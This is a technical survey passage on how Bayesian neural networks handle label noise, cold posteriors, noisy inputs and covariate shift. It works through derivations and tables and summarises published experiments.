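For classification, suppose that whoever records the labels gets each one right with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise picks one of the other $J-1$ classes at random. A case can then carry the label $j$ in two ways. Its true class may be $j$ and the record correct, or its true class may be another one and the record wrong. If the network gives class $j$ the probability $p_j$, adding the two possibilities gives the probability of the recorded label:

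$$\tilde p_j=(1-\eta)\,p_j+\frac{\eta}{J-1}\,(1-p_j).$$

*rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) uses the same description of uniform label noise. The new likelihood is the product of $\tilde p$ over the training cases, and the rest of the Bayesian calculation is unchanged.

With two classes and $\eta=0.1$, the formula becomes $\tilde p=0.1+0.8p$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the recorded class. The table shows the effect on a single label. A label's pull is the gradient of its log loss, which determines how strongly the label moves the weights.

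| Network's probability for the recorded class | Log loss, usual likelihood | Log loss, 10% flips | Pull relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.71 | 44% |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.29 | 0.8% |

A label keeps most of its influence if it matches the network's prediction, but loses almost all of it if it contradicts a confident prediction. The log loss cannot exceed $\log10\approx2.30$.

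Now take the coin that landed heads three times, and let each toss have a 0.1 chance of entering the record wrongly. The likelihood becomes $(0.1+0.8\theta)^3$, and under a uniform prior the posterior mean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta\,(0.1+0.8\theta)^3\,d\theta}{\int_0^1(0.1+0.8\theta)^3\,d\theta}\approx0.775,$$

compared with 0.80 when the record is reliable. The maximum-likelihood solution stays at 1, because the likelihood still rises all the way to $\theta=1$. A record of nine heads and one tail has a different effect.

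| Estimated P(heads) | 3 heads, reliable record | 3 heads, 10% errors | 9 heads and 1 tail, reliable record | 9 heads and 1 tail, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 1 |
| MAP, prior favouring fair coins | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.833 | 0.852 |
| Average, uniform prior | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.833 | 0.859 |

The single tail may now be a recording error, so all three estimates rise. Maximum likelihood gives the highest estimate because it attributes the tail entirely to error and gives a real tail zero probability. A correct noise model can therefore make an unregularised single fit more extreme on a small sample. In this example, averaging or a sensible prior prevents that.

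These figures are forecasts of how the coin will land. The probability that the next entry in the record is heads is lower, at $0.1+0.8\times0.775=0.72$ after three heads. An experiment needs the first forecast if it scores predictions against clean test labels, and the second if the test labels are noisy.

If the error rate $\eta$ is unknown, we can give it a prior and average over it as well as the weights. Coin tosses alone cannot separate the coin's bias from the error rate, because a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and is recorded without errors produces the same data as a two-headed coin recorded with 10% errors. A classifier has more information because similar inputs usually share a class, so a label that differs from those of similar inputs looks like a mistake.

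But a large network can also reproduce every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Maximising the likelihood over $w$ and $\eta$ together gives $\eta=0$, because a perfect fit with no errors has a likelihood of 1. The posterior also depends on the prior probability of each explanation. With 200 binary labels, 10% of them wrong, a network that represents the true pattern and has $\eta=0.1$ has a log-likelihood of about −65. Settings that memorise the labels have a log-likelihood of 0, but they have more posterior probability than the settings with the true pattern only if their prior probability is more than $e^{-65}$ times as large.

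Results from Wilson and Izmailov suggest that weight settings that memorise the labels occupy a small share. Their estimate of the evidence for an image classifier fell as they randomised more of the labels in CIFAR-10, although the same network could fit completely random labels perfectly. Whether the share is small enough depends on the network and the dataset. Someone fitting a single network can avoid the problem by choosing $\eta$ on held-out cases, where memorising the training labels does not help.

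If some classes are easier to confuse than others, one can replace the uniform rate with a table of probabilities $T_{kj}$ that a case of true class $k$ carries the label $j$, which gives $\tilde p_j=\sum_kT_{kj}\,p_k$. With few data, most entries would be estimated from a handful of mistakes, so the prior on $T$ would matter a good deal.

### Large errors in measured targets

In regression, a heavy-tailed distribution does the same job. If $r=y-f(x,w)$ is the difference between a target and the network's output, Student's t-distribution has the density

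$$p(y\mid x,w)\propto\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of ordinary errors, and a smaller $\nu$ makes large errors more likely. We can derive this density by giving each target its own noise variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$, drawing $\lambda$ from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape $\nu/2$, and integrating $\lambda$ out. The likelihood therefore averages over how reliable each measurement might be.

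The pull of a target, relative to its pull under a Gaussian, is

$$\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+r^2/\sigma^2}.$$

With $\nu=3$, a target one standard deviation from the prediction has the same pull as before, but one ten standard deviations away has only 4% of its previous pull. That is why the reading of 10 barely moved the estimate in the opening example. In a 1995 passage that Wilson and Izmailov quote, MacKay recommended including a parameter for the heaviness of the tails so that the data can help set it. But a small dataset may contain only one outlier or none, and then the estimate of $\nu$ depends largely on its prior. Even with heavy tails, a symmetric error distribution cannot reveal that an instrument always reads too high.

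### A single fit can use the same protection

These likelihoods don't require averaging. Maximising one, with or without weight decay, can give a single network that discounts suspicious labels. If only the Bayesian network had a noise model, the comparison would therefore mix the effect of averaging with the effect of the noise model. A fair test gives the single network the same noise model or a robust loss, which is a training objective designed to limit the influence of outliers.

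Jana and Ghosh list robust losses for classifiers, including mean absolute error, generalised cross-entropy and a version of log loss that leaves out the worst-fitting cases. Their own family of losses has two tuning parameters, $\beta$ and $\lambda$. When $\lambda=0$, the term that pulls the network towards the recorded class is, up to a constant factor, $p^\beta$ times its size under log loss, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to that class. With $\beta=0.5$, a label to which the network gives probability 0.01 has a tenth of the pull it would have under log loss, ignoring the constant.

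They also prove a limit on how much uniform label noise can raise the best achievable loss on clean data. The limit is proportional to $\eta/(J-1-J\eta)$, so with ten classes ($J=10$) it almost triples when the error rate $\eta$ goes from 20% to 40%. It becomes infinite at 90%, where the labels carry no information. On three image datasets, the method was more robust to corrupted labels and stayed competitive in accuracy on clean data. All of these gains came from single networks.

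### Why the usual classifier has no setting for label quality

The usual likelihood for classification is the softmax likelihood, named after the function that turns the network's score for each class into probabilities. It has no counterpart to the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in regression. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem this causes with a dataset in which a few points lie among points of another class. The boundary between the classes should ignore those points if the labels are unreliable and bend around them if the labels are reliable. A Bayesian neural network with the same prior and softmax likelihood gives the same answer in both situations, so it must do badly in at least one.

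Their analysis uses the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. Suppose that, before seeing a label, all sets of probabilities for $C$ classes are equally plausible at an input. After one label, the recorded class has an average probability of

$$\frac{2}{C+1}.$$

For a coin, this is 2/3, the predicted chance of heads after seeing one head. For 100 classes, it is about 2%, which is far too low if the labels are almost certainly right. A real network's prior is not uniform over class probabilities, and other images also affect its prediction, so its confidence may be higher or lower.

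One way to change the confidence is to raise the likelihood to the power $1/T$, which counts every label $1/T$ times and gives an average of $(1+1/T)/(C+1/T)$. Kapoor and colleagues also propose a noisy Dirichlet model, adapted from earlier work on Gaussian processes, which place a prior directly on functions. The model keeps the softmax likelihood but adds a prior, with a parameter $\alpha$, that favours confident predictions at the training inputs, whatever the predicted class. The average becomes $(1+\alpha)/(1+C\alpha)$. For 100 classes, either $T=0.01$ or $\alpha=0.01$ raises the average from 2% to 50.5%. Larger values of $\alpha$ suit noisier labels.

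Unlike the flip likelihood, neither adjustment singles out suspicious labels. Setting $T=10$ divides every log loss by ten, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction still affects the fit much more than one that agrees with it.

Even so, the adjustments helped with wrong labels. Kapoor and colleagues corrupted varying shares of the labels in CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and sampled the weights of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. At every noise level, a suitable $T$ or $\alpha$ gave clearly better test accuracy than the standard likelihood, but different levels needed different settings. On Tiny ImageNet with heavy noise, the noisy Dirichlet model was also much more accurate than the tempered likelihood.

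The plotted results somewhat favour the adjustable models, because they use the best of eight temperatures and the best of six values of $\alpha$, while the standard likelihood had nothing to tune. Every model in the comparison averaged over sampled weights, so the experiment shows the value of changing the likelihood, not of averaging. The image datasets were also large. The study includes a small problem, two spirals with 150 points and 20 flipped labels, but it uses Gaussian processes and compares only the confidence of the predictions.

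### The dispute over cold posteriors

The choice of temperature became controversial when Wenzel and colleagues published *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* in 2020. They sampled the weights of large networks from a cold posterior,

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T},\qquad T<1.$$

According to Kapoor and colleagues, the cold posterior predicted better than ordinary training, while the proper posterior at $T=1$ could do worse. Lowering $T$ concentrates the distribution around the MAP solution, so if averaging helps only when $T$ is small, the spread of plausible weights may contribute little to the improvement. The Bayesian average is guaranteed to predict best only if the prior and likelihood are both correct, so the dispute is mostly about which of them was wrong.

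**Data augmentation.** Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped, shifted or cropped copies of each picture. Kapoor and colleagues show that when a sampler draws one of $K$ altered versions $t_k(x_i)$ at each step, it samples in the long run from

$$p(w)\prod_{i=1}^n\prod_{k=1}^Kp\big(y_i\mid t_k(x_i),w\big)^{1/K}.$$

Each version of a picture counts as $1/K$ of an observation. If the network's predictions for the versions were unrelated, the label would count only $1/K$ as much for the original picture, and a temperature of $1/K$ would restore its weight. If the predictions were all the same, the $K$ factors would multiply to give the ordinary likelihood, and no correction would be needed.

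Real augmentations lie between these extremes. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best temperature for test log loss was about 1 with simple flips, between 0.01 and 0.1 with random crops, and 0.0001 or lower with AugMix, which alters images in very diverse ways. Izmailov and colleagues, whose HMC sampler needed no random batches, found that low temperatures lost their advantage in all of Wenzel and colleagues' examples when augmentation was turned off. The noisy Dirichlet model eliminated this advantage even with augmentation on. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was roughly constant across temperatures, whereas the softmax likelihood was most accurate at $T=0.001$.

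Augmentation does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. Kapoor and colleagues report that Noci and colleagues produced the effect without augmentation by training on a subset of the data. This matters for small datasets, though Kapoor and colleagues suspect a separate problem there, which is that the posterior stays too broad along some directions in weight space.

**Curation.** *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes much of the effect to how people assemble image datasets. Suppose that $S$ people label every picture independently and the dataset includes only those on which all agree. The probability that all of them choose class $y$ is $p(y\mid x,w)^S$, so the likelihood has the same form as one with a temperature of $1/S$. If one person would choose "cat" with probability 0.6, five people would all choose it only about 8% of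 the time, and most such pictures never enter the dataset.

In simulations, the best temperature fell as $S$ rose and was roughly $1/S$. When Aitchison included the rejected pictures and used the correct likelihood, $T=1$ was best again. The test on real data used galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. Lowering the temperature changed the test error and log loss by a factor of about three with 2,500 training images chosen for strong agreement among volunteers, but by only about 20% with 2,500 chosen at random.

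Aitchison also trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with about 50 human labels each. A low temperature helped a lot with one label per picture and much less with all 50. This drop is partly automatic, since 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, much as a low temperature would. Aitchison accepts this but argues that a Bayesian should use all the labels anyway.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian prior on weights was why colder posteriors predicted better, because networks drawn from that prior tended to assign almost every image to the same class. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced this behaviour with a prior variance of 10 and showed that a smaller variance removed it. Even with the large variance, the posterior quickly lost this tendency as training data were added. In an experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, no prior variance at $T=1$ matched the accuracy of a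 colder posterior, so a badly scaled Gaussian prior cannot be the only cause. Other shapes of prior may still matter.

Aitchison then added noise to the CIFAR-10 training labels. As the noise increased, low temperatures lost their advantage, and eventually temperatures close to 1 gave better accuracy and log loss. Aitchison argues that a poor prior on weights would not produce this reversal, because adding noise to the labels leaves the prior unchanged. The result does not distinguish between the curation and augmentation explanations, since under both, the model treats clean labels as less reliable than they are and would therefore suit noisy labels better.

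Cold posteriors are a weaker objection to averaging over weights when labels are noisy. The best evidence for them comes from carefully checked labels, almost all of which deserve more trust than the softmax likelihood gives them. When many labels were wrong, the standard temperature was closer to the best one.

Aitchison also found the effect, very strongly, in MAP fits of a ResNet-18, which don't average over weights. The version of temperature used there strengthens the likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged. For a single network, this is equivalent to reducing weight decay, so practitioners who tune weight decay on held-out data are also choosing a temperature, often without describing it that way. If such a fit is compared with an average over a posterior fixed at $T=1$, only the single fit has had its temperature tuned.

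A low temperature can help on small datasets too. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification*, Mohan, Scaife and colleagues (2022) studied a field whose largest labelled datasets have about 1,000 images. Their variational network needed a cold posterior to predict well. Augmentation improved the results, but neither it nor a training objective meant to allow for misspecification removed the effect. The effect was weaker with a prior that favours weights near zero. They attribute the effect to overly effective curation, although a variational approximation can also need a lower temperature to compensate for its errors.

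### Double descent with a fifth of the labels reshuffled

Wilson and Izmailov report one of the clearest cases in which averaging helped with wrong labels. They reshuffled 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, and trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, the test error fell, rose and fell again as the networks became wider, a pattern called double descent. The error rises when a network is flexible enough to start overfitting the wrong labels.

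SWAG, which averages over a Gaussian around one solution, reduced the rise but did not remove it. MultiSWAG, which combines such Gaussians from several training runs, removed it. Its error and log loss improved steadily with width, and more training runs reduced the error further. Since both methods use the same kind of Gaussian, the difference must come from including several solutions. These results used the standard likelihood, which does not account for wrong labels, so averaging can reduce the damage from wrong labels even when the model does not include them. A plausible reason is that networks from different starts fit the wrong labels in different ways, so their errors on new pictures partly cancel.

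The experiment provides little evidence about scarce data. Wilson and Izmailov varied the width of the network but not the size of the dataset, and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training pictures, about 40,000 of which kept their correct labels. A network can be flexible relative to a dataset of that size and still have far more information than 200 noisy points would supply. Testing the claim about small samples would require repeating the comparison with fewer pictures.

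There are also remedies other than averaging. Wilson and Izmailov cite Nakkiran and colleagues, who reduced double descent in single networks by carefully tuning weight decay. The comparison with SGD left out single networks trained with a flip likelihood or a robust loss, either of which would address the wrong labels directly.

### Label-noise experiments from 2026

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results about the benefits of averaging, partly because some measure whether predictions become more accurate, while others measure only whether the model's uncertainty responds to the noise.

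In *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data*, Anteneh (2026) trained neural networks to estimate a property of a simulated quantum system from 48 time delays between photons. Anteneh added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.52 to the training targets, which is substantial given that the true test values ranged from 0 to 2.1. An ensemble of ten networks had a lower error than a single network for most of those values, and its estimates varied less.

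However, the ensemble and the single network used different losses. Each member of the ensemble predicted a variance as well as a mean and trained on Gaussian log loss, while the single network minimised squared error or a logarithmic version of it. Averaging would be expected to lower the variance, but confirming that it was the cause would require testing a single network with the ensemble's loss. The dataset had 40,000 examples, which is 1% of what an earlier study of the problem used but still not small.

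Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, deliberately held accuracy roughly equal. Their simulated task was to identify which of six proteins binds to a DNA sequence, with 2,000 sequences per protein. They swapped the labels of half the sequences for two of the proteins, which affected about a sixth of the training set. Nothing in the labels could then distinguish those two classes, so even a perfect method could expect no more than

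$$\frac{4+2\times0.5}{6}\approx0.83$$

accuracy on clean test data. A deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a variational Bayesian network all reached 0.77 to 0.80, except for one run of the Bayesian network at 0.67. The Bayesian network had the worst log loss and Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

The Bayesian network's uncertainty rose most on the corrupted classes. Saran and colleagues measured how much the predicted probabilities varied between sampled networks. The typical spread grew about 90-fold on the two swapped classes and about 9-fold on the others. The contrast was even sharper for dropout and weaker for the ensemble. This could help someone find suspect labels, but it is not quite the right response to label noise. A model that correctly treated the two classes as indistinguishable would give each a probability near one half, with little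 variation between sampled networks. Saran and colleagues take the variation as a sign that the networks were fitting the wrong labels.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, tested whether label noise affects estimates of epistemic uncertainty. They randomly replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a variational posterior over the whole network, epistemic uncertainty changed by less than 0.05% for every 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. With a Bayesian final layer on a pretrained network, it changed by 0.7% to 2%. These results show only how well each method separates the two kinds of uncertainty, not how accurate its predictions are.

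The results may differ from those of the genomics experiment because the type of noise was different. Random replacement spreads errors thinly over all ten classes and leaves the correct label the most common one, while the swaps in the DNA data made two classes impossible to tell apart. The image datasets were also at least about five times as large, and the two studies approximated the posterior differently, so we can't tell from them which factor mattered.

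## Dealing with noisy inputs

The effect of input noise depends on which inputs are noisy. If the training inputs and the new inputs carry the same noise, Bayesian averaging works as usual. If only the training inputs are noisy, the average and a single MAP fit both learn too weak a relation between input and target. If only the new inputs are noisy, an accurately computed average can do much worse than the MAP fit. The average can also do worse on clean inputs when the training set is very small.

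### The same noise in training and in use

Let $z$ be the true input and $x=z+u$ the recorded one, where $u$ is noise. If only recorded inputs will ever be available, we need the probability of the target $y$ given $x$, not given $z$. The training pairs $(x,y)$ are examples of this relation, so a network can learn it without a model of the noise. The noise adds to the aleatoric uncertainty about the target, as in the noisy XOR data when new points are as noisy as the training points.

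Take the line $y=z$, where $z$ has variance 1 and $u$ has variance 0.5, and both are Gaussian and independent. The best prediction from a recorded input is

$$\mathbb E[y\mid x]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}\,x=\frac23\,x.$$

The true slope is 1, but a recorded input of 3 most likely comes from a true input of about 2, so the smaller slope predicts better. The true slope is best for exact inputs.

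| Slope used for prediction | Mean squared error, noisy new inputs | Mean squared error, exact new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

When the relation is curved, the targets scatter more widely around the prediction where the curve is steep, because a small error in the input there corresponds to a large change in the target. In this example, a curve $f$ would give the targets a variance of roughly $\sigma^2+f'(z)^2/3$. The usual regression likelihood has the same $\sigma$ everywhere, so it cannot describe this variation, and Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment showed that uneven noise can make an average overfit. A network that predicts a variance as well as a mean can avoid the problem. Classifiers are less affected, because their predicted probabilities can already be close to one half in some regions and close to 0 or 1 in others.

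### Noisy training inputs and exact new ones

Suppose the training inputs came from a noisy sensor and the new inputs come from a precise one. Least squares still gives a slope of about 2/3, although the correct slope for the new inputs is 1. Errors in the targets tend to cancel out, but errors in the inputs spread the points horizontally, which flattens the fitted line. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation bias or regression dilution.

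Neither more data nor averaging over weights corrects this. The number of examples does not appear in the formula for the slope, and adding examples only narrows the posterior around the wrong value. If the targets are exact and the prior is flat, the posterior for the slope is centred near 2/3 with a standard deviation of about $0.47/\sqrt n$. The true slope is therefore ten standard deviations from the centre with 200 examples, and a hundred with 20,000.

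*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025) shows that networks behave the same way. Ting trained a network with over 4,000 weights on 1,000 examples of $y=2x$ with noise in the inputs. When the noise had the same standard deviation as the true inputs, the predictions rose only half as fast as the true targets. When the noise had a third of that standard deviation, they rose about 0.9 times as fast. Both results match the formula for a line, and changing the strength of weight decay made no difference. Ting did not test averaging over weights, but argues that it would not help because every network in the average would still treat the recorded inputs as exact.

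The test inputs in these experiments were also noisy, so the slope measures bias, not overall accuracy. When the noise is as large as the signal, restoring the full slope of a line doubles the mean squared error of individual predictions. But the correction can still be worthwhile for other purposes. Ting wants to estimate the metallicity of stars, a logarithmic measure of their heavy elements, from their spectra. In simulations with ten informative pixels and 10% noise, the bias made a star with a metallicity of −2 appear to have about −1.5. This bias makes the rarest stars harder to find and the estimated distribution of metallicity too narrow.

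### Integrating over the true inputs

The Bayesian remedy treats each true input as another unknown and integrates over it, just as it integrates over the weights. This gives an errors-in-variables model, whose likelihood is

$$p(D\mid w)=\prod_{i=1}^n\int p(x_i\mid z_i)\,p(y_i\mid z_i,w)\,p(z_i)\,dz_i,$$

where $p(z_i)$ is a prior for the true inputs and constant factors do not matter. In the linear example, a recorded input $x$ implies a true input with mean $2x/3$ and variance $1/3$. A line with slope $\beta$ therefore predicts a target of $2\beta x/3$ on average. The recorded data have a slope of 2/3, so the likelihood peaks near $\beta=1$. The same model can then predict from exact inputs with $\beta z$ and from noisy ones with $2\beta x/3$.

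This works only if we know how large the input noise is, for example from repeated measurements or the instrument's specifications. In the Gaussian example, the recorded data give only the variances of $x$ and $y$ and their covariance. These three numbers are not enough to determine four unknowns: the slope, the variance of the true inputs and the two noise variances. An analyst who assumed an input noise variance of 0.25 instead of 0.5 would get a slope of 0.8, and one who assumed 0.75 would get 1.33.

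The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because multiplying the fitted slope by 1.5, as it does here, multiplies its standard deviation by 1.5 too. If the targets have noise of variance 5, the corrected slope has a lower mean squared error than the biased one only with more than about 40 examples. When data are scarce and the targets are noisy, it can therefore be better to leave the bias in place.

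In *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, Martin and Elster (2021) applied the Bayesian model to networks. They used Monte Carlo dropout to average over the weights and drew five possible true inputs for each recorded one, which roughly doubled the training time. One of their tasks had 300 noisy points around a hat-shaped curve, and another had 100,000 points from a function of five inputs. The comparison network also averaged over weights but took the inputs as exact. The table shows each model's root-mean-square error against noisy targets and its coverage, which is how often the true curve lay within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction (ideally about 95% of the time).

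| Task | Input noise (standard deviation) | Error, inputs taken as exact | Error, errors in variables | Coverage, inputs taken as exact | Coverage, errors in variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat-shaped curve | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 90% | 97% |
| Hat-shaped curve | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 72% | 91% |
| Five inputs | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 80% | 96% |
| Five inputs | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 42% | 79% |

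Integrating over the inputs made the stated uncertainty much more realistic but did not reduce the error. Part of the gain in coverage is automatic, because the comparison network's interval reflects only uncertainty about the weights. The lack of a gain in error is less surprising because Martin and Elster gave the true inputs a flat prior, fixed the ratio between the two noise levels and learned their common scale. For a straight line, $y$ given $x$ then has mean $\beta x$ and a variance that can take any value, so the likelihood peaks at the ordinary least-squares slope, which is 2/3 in the example above. Their general formulas also allow a Gaussian prior for the true inputs, which would remove the shrinkage if its variance were right.

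*DnNP* (2026) adapts neural processes to noisy inputs. Neural processes are networks trained on many related datasets so that they can predict from a few examples of a new one. Ordinary neural processes treat recorded inputs as exact, while *DnNP* learns an approximate distribution of the true input given the recorded one and averages its predictions over that distribution. The paper proves that this larger family of predictions contains the best possible prediction from noisy inputs. This does not guarantee that training on limited data will find that prediction, because the proof concerns what the model can represent.

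One can also estimate the true inputs instead of integrating over them. Ting's method, LatentNN, adds an adjustable value $\hat z_i$ for every training input and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(y_i-f(\hat z_i,w))^2}{\sigma_y^2}+\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(x_i-\hat z_i)^2}{\sigma_x^2}$$

over the weights and the $\hat z_i$ together. The second sum keeps each estimate near its recorded value. With one input, this restored the full slope on average even when the noise was as large as the signal. With three correlated inputs at that noise level, it raised the slope only from about 0.2 to 0.7. Each of these experiments used 1,000 training examples, so they do not show how the method would perform with a hundred.

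Estimating the inputs takes less computation than integrating over them but can be less reliable. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) points out that in some such models, fitting the weights and the unknown inputs together by maximum likelihood gives wrong answers however much data there is, because every new example adds a new unknown. Suppose, for example, that both coordinates of each point have noise of the same unknown variance $\sigma^2$. The best $\hat z_i$ puts the estimated point at the nearest place on the fitted line, which leaves only the perpendicular error. Maximum likelihood averages the square of that error over both coordinates, so it estimates the variance as $\sigma^2/2$. Ting avoids this problem by supplying both noise variances in advance.

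### Adding noise during training

A common way to make networks more robust is to add random noise to the training inputs. If the added noise $\varepsilon$ has a small variance $s^2$ in every input, the average squared error is approximately

$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[(y-f(x+\varepsilon))^2\big]\approx(y-f(x))^2+s^2\,|\nabla f(x)|^2.$$

Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that a further term, which depends on the curvature of $f$, vanishes near the best fit. Adding noise to the inputs therefore regularises the model by penalising steep functions. For a line with slope $\beta$, the penalty is $s^2\beta^2$, which is ordinary weight decay.

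Adding noise to the training inputs helps when they are clean and the new inputs will be noisy. In the linear example, adding noise of variance 0.5 to clean training inputs lowers the slope from 1 to 2/3, which is the best slope for new inputs with that much noise. But if the training inputs are already that noisy and the new ones are exact, adding more noise of variance 0.5 is a mistake, because it lowers the slope further, from 2/3 to 1/2. Ting argues, again without testing it, that training with added noise leaves the shrinkage unchanged, but the linear calculation shows that it makes the shrinkage worse.

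### Corrupted inputs at test time

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, that an accurately computed Bayesian average can be less robust than a single network under covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the labels stays the same. This counts against a common recommendation to use Bayesian averaging for networks that are trained on clean inputs and then given corrupted ones. Researchers who recommend it argue that plausible networks will disagree about an unfamiliar input, so their average will be suitably cautious.

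Their most striking example is the 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled with HMC. On clean test images, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. On the most strongly pixelated images, which a person could still recognise, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP solution.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues then ran HMC on smaller networks, using MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. With a convolutional network and a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the HMC average did no better than guessing on digits with added fog or brightness. A deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. The next table gives accuracies for a network with two fully connected hidden layers. The middle column shows results for variational inference with independent Gaussians.

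| Test digits | MAP | Variational average | HMC average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Added brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Too few HMC samples cannot explain the gap, because increasing the number from 100 to 1,200 raised the average's accuracy on brightened digits only from 22.3% to 23.4%. The average's uncertainty held up better than its accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the small network's average had a better log loss than the MAP solution overall, but a worse one on the most heavily pixelated images. Under heavy corruption, its log loss was much worse than the ensemble's. For the 20-layer network, the average had a slightly worse log loss than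 the MAP solution at the highest level of corruption.

### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

The explanation starts with inputs that are always zero in training, such as the many pixels near the edge of MNIST pictures that are black (value 0) in every training image. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues call these dead pixels and prove what happens to the weights attached to them.

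**Lemma.** Suppose input $x_i$ is zero in every training example, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from that input to hidden unit $j$. If $w_{ij}$ is independent of all the other weights under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior.

**Proof.** The weight affects the network only through the product $w_{ij}x_i$, which is zero for every training example. The likelihood therefore depends only on the other weights, $w_{\text{rest}}$. Bayes' rule gives

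$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})}{p(D)}\;p(w_{ij}).$$

The fraction does not contain $w_{ij}$, so it is the posterior for the other weights, and $w_{ij}$ keeps the distribution $p(w_{ij})$. $\square$

The MAP solution sets a dead pixel's weight $w_{ij}$ to the peak of its prior, which is zero for a zero-mean Gaussian. The pixel therefore has no effect on the MAP network's output, whatever value it takes later. Each network drawn from the posterior has a random value for this weight instead.

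These random numbers have no effect until a corruption makes the pixel nonzero. Suppose 100 dead pixels take the value 3 and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Together, these pixels add a random amount with standard deviation $\sqrt{100}\times3\times0.1=3$ to the input of each hidden unit. If a ReLU unit would otherwise receive an input of 1, its output in the MAP network is still 1. Across networks drawn from the posterior, its output is zero 37% of the time and averages 1.76.

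In a linear model, the random contributions would cancel in the average prediction and only widen its uncertainty. ReLU units set negative values to zero, so the contributions do not cancel. As the corruption grows, the class each sampled network predicts comes to depend almost entirely on its random weights.

This is consistent with the proof that averaging has the lowest expected log loss when the model is correct, because here the prior is wrong about inputs that never varied in the training data. A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight implies that edge pixels are as likely to matter as central ones. If the true network came from that prior, brightening the edge could change the correct label, and a MAP network that ignored the change would be overconfident. In reality, adding a grey border to a 7 does not change its label.

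### From dead pixels to linear dependencies

The lemma also covers inputs that are never zero but always satisfy a linear relation. Suppose two pixels are equal in every training image. The data then constrain the sum of their weights, $w_1+w_2$, but not the difference, $w_1-w_2$. If noise makes the pixels unequal, that difference will affect the network's output.

For the general case, let $c$ be a vector of length 1 such that $c\cdot x=0$ for every training input. We can rotate the input coordinates so that $c$ becomes the first axis. Rotating each hidden unit's weights in the same way changes neither the products $w\cdot x$ nor an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances $\alpha^2$. The first rotated input is zero in every training example, so the lemma applies. Thus $c\cdot w$ keeps its prior distribution $\mathcal N(0,\alpha^2)$, while the MAP solution sets it to zero. If $c\cdot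 x$ is a nonzero constant, the same argument works once we treat the unit's bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked this by adding noise to MNIST images along chosen directions. The average and the MAP solution were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation had little effect on the MAP solution but greatly reduced the accuracy of the average.

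Convolutional networks have no separate weights for edge pixels, so what matters is the linear relations within the small patches that each filter covers. The Bayesian average performed well on digits shifted sideways, which leaves the patches largely unchanged, but badly on digits with Gaussian noise, which breaks the relations within them.

### What this means for small training sets

With few examples, linear dependencies among the pixels are unavoidable. An MNIST image has $28\times28=784$ pixels. A training set of 100 images spans at most 100 directions, so there are at least 684 directions in which every training image has a component of zero. For each hidden unit in the first layer, at least 684 independent combinations of weights therefore keep their full prior spread. Even a clean new digit will usually have some component in those directions, so averaging over the weights can make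 predictions worse without any noise in the input.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared the two methods on small training sets, using the fully connected network.

| Training images | MAP accuracy | HMC average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

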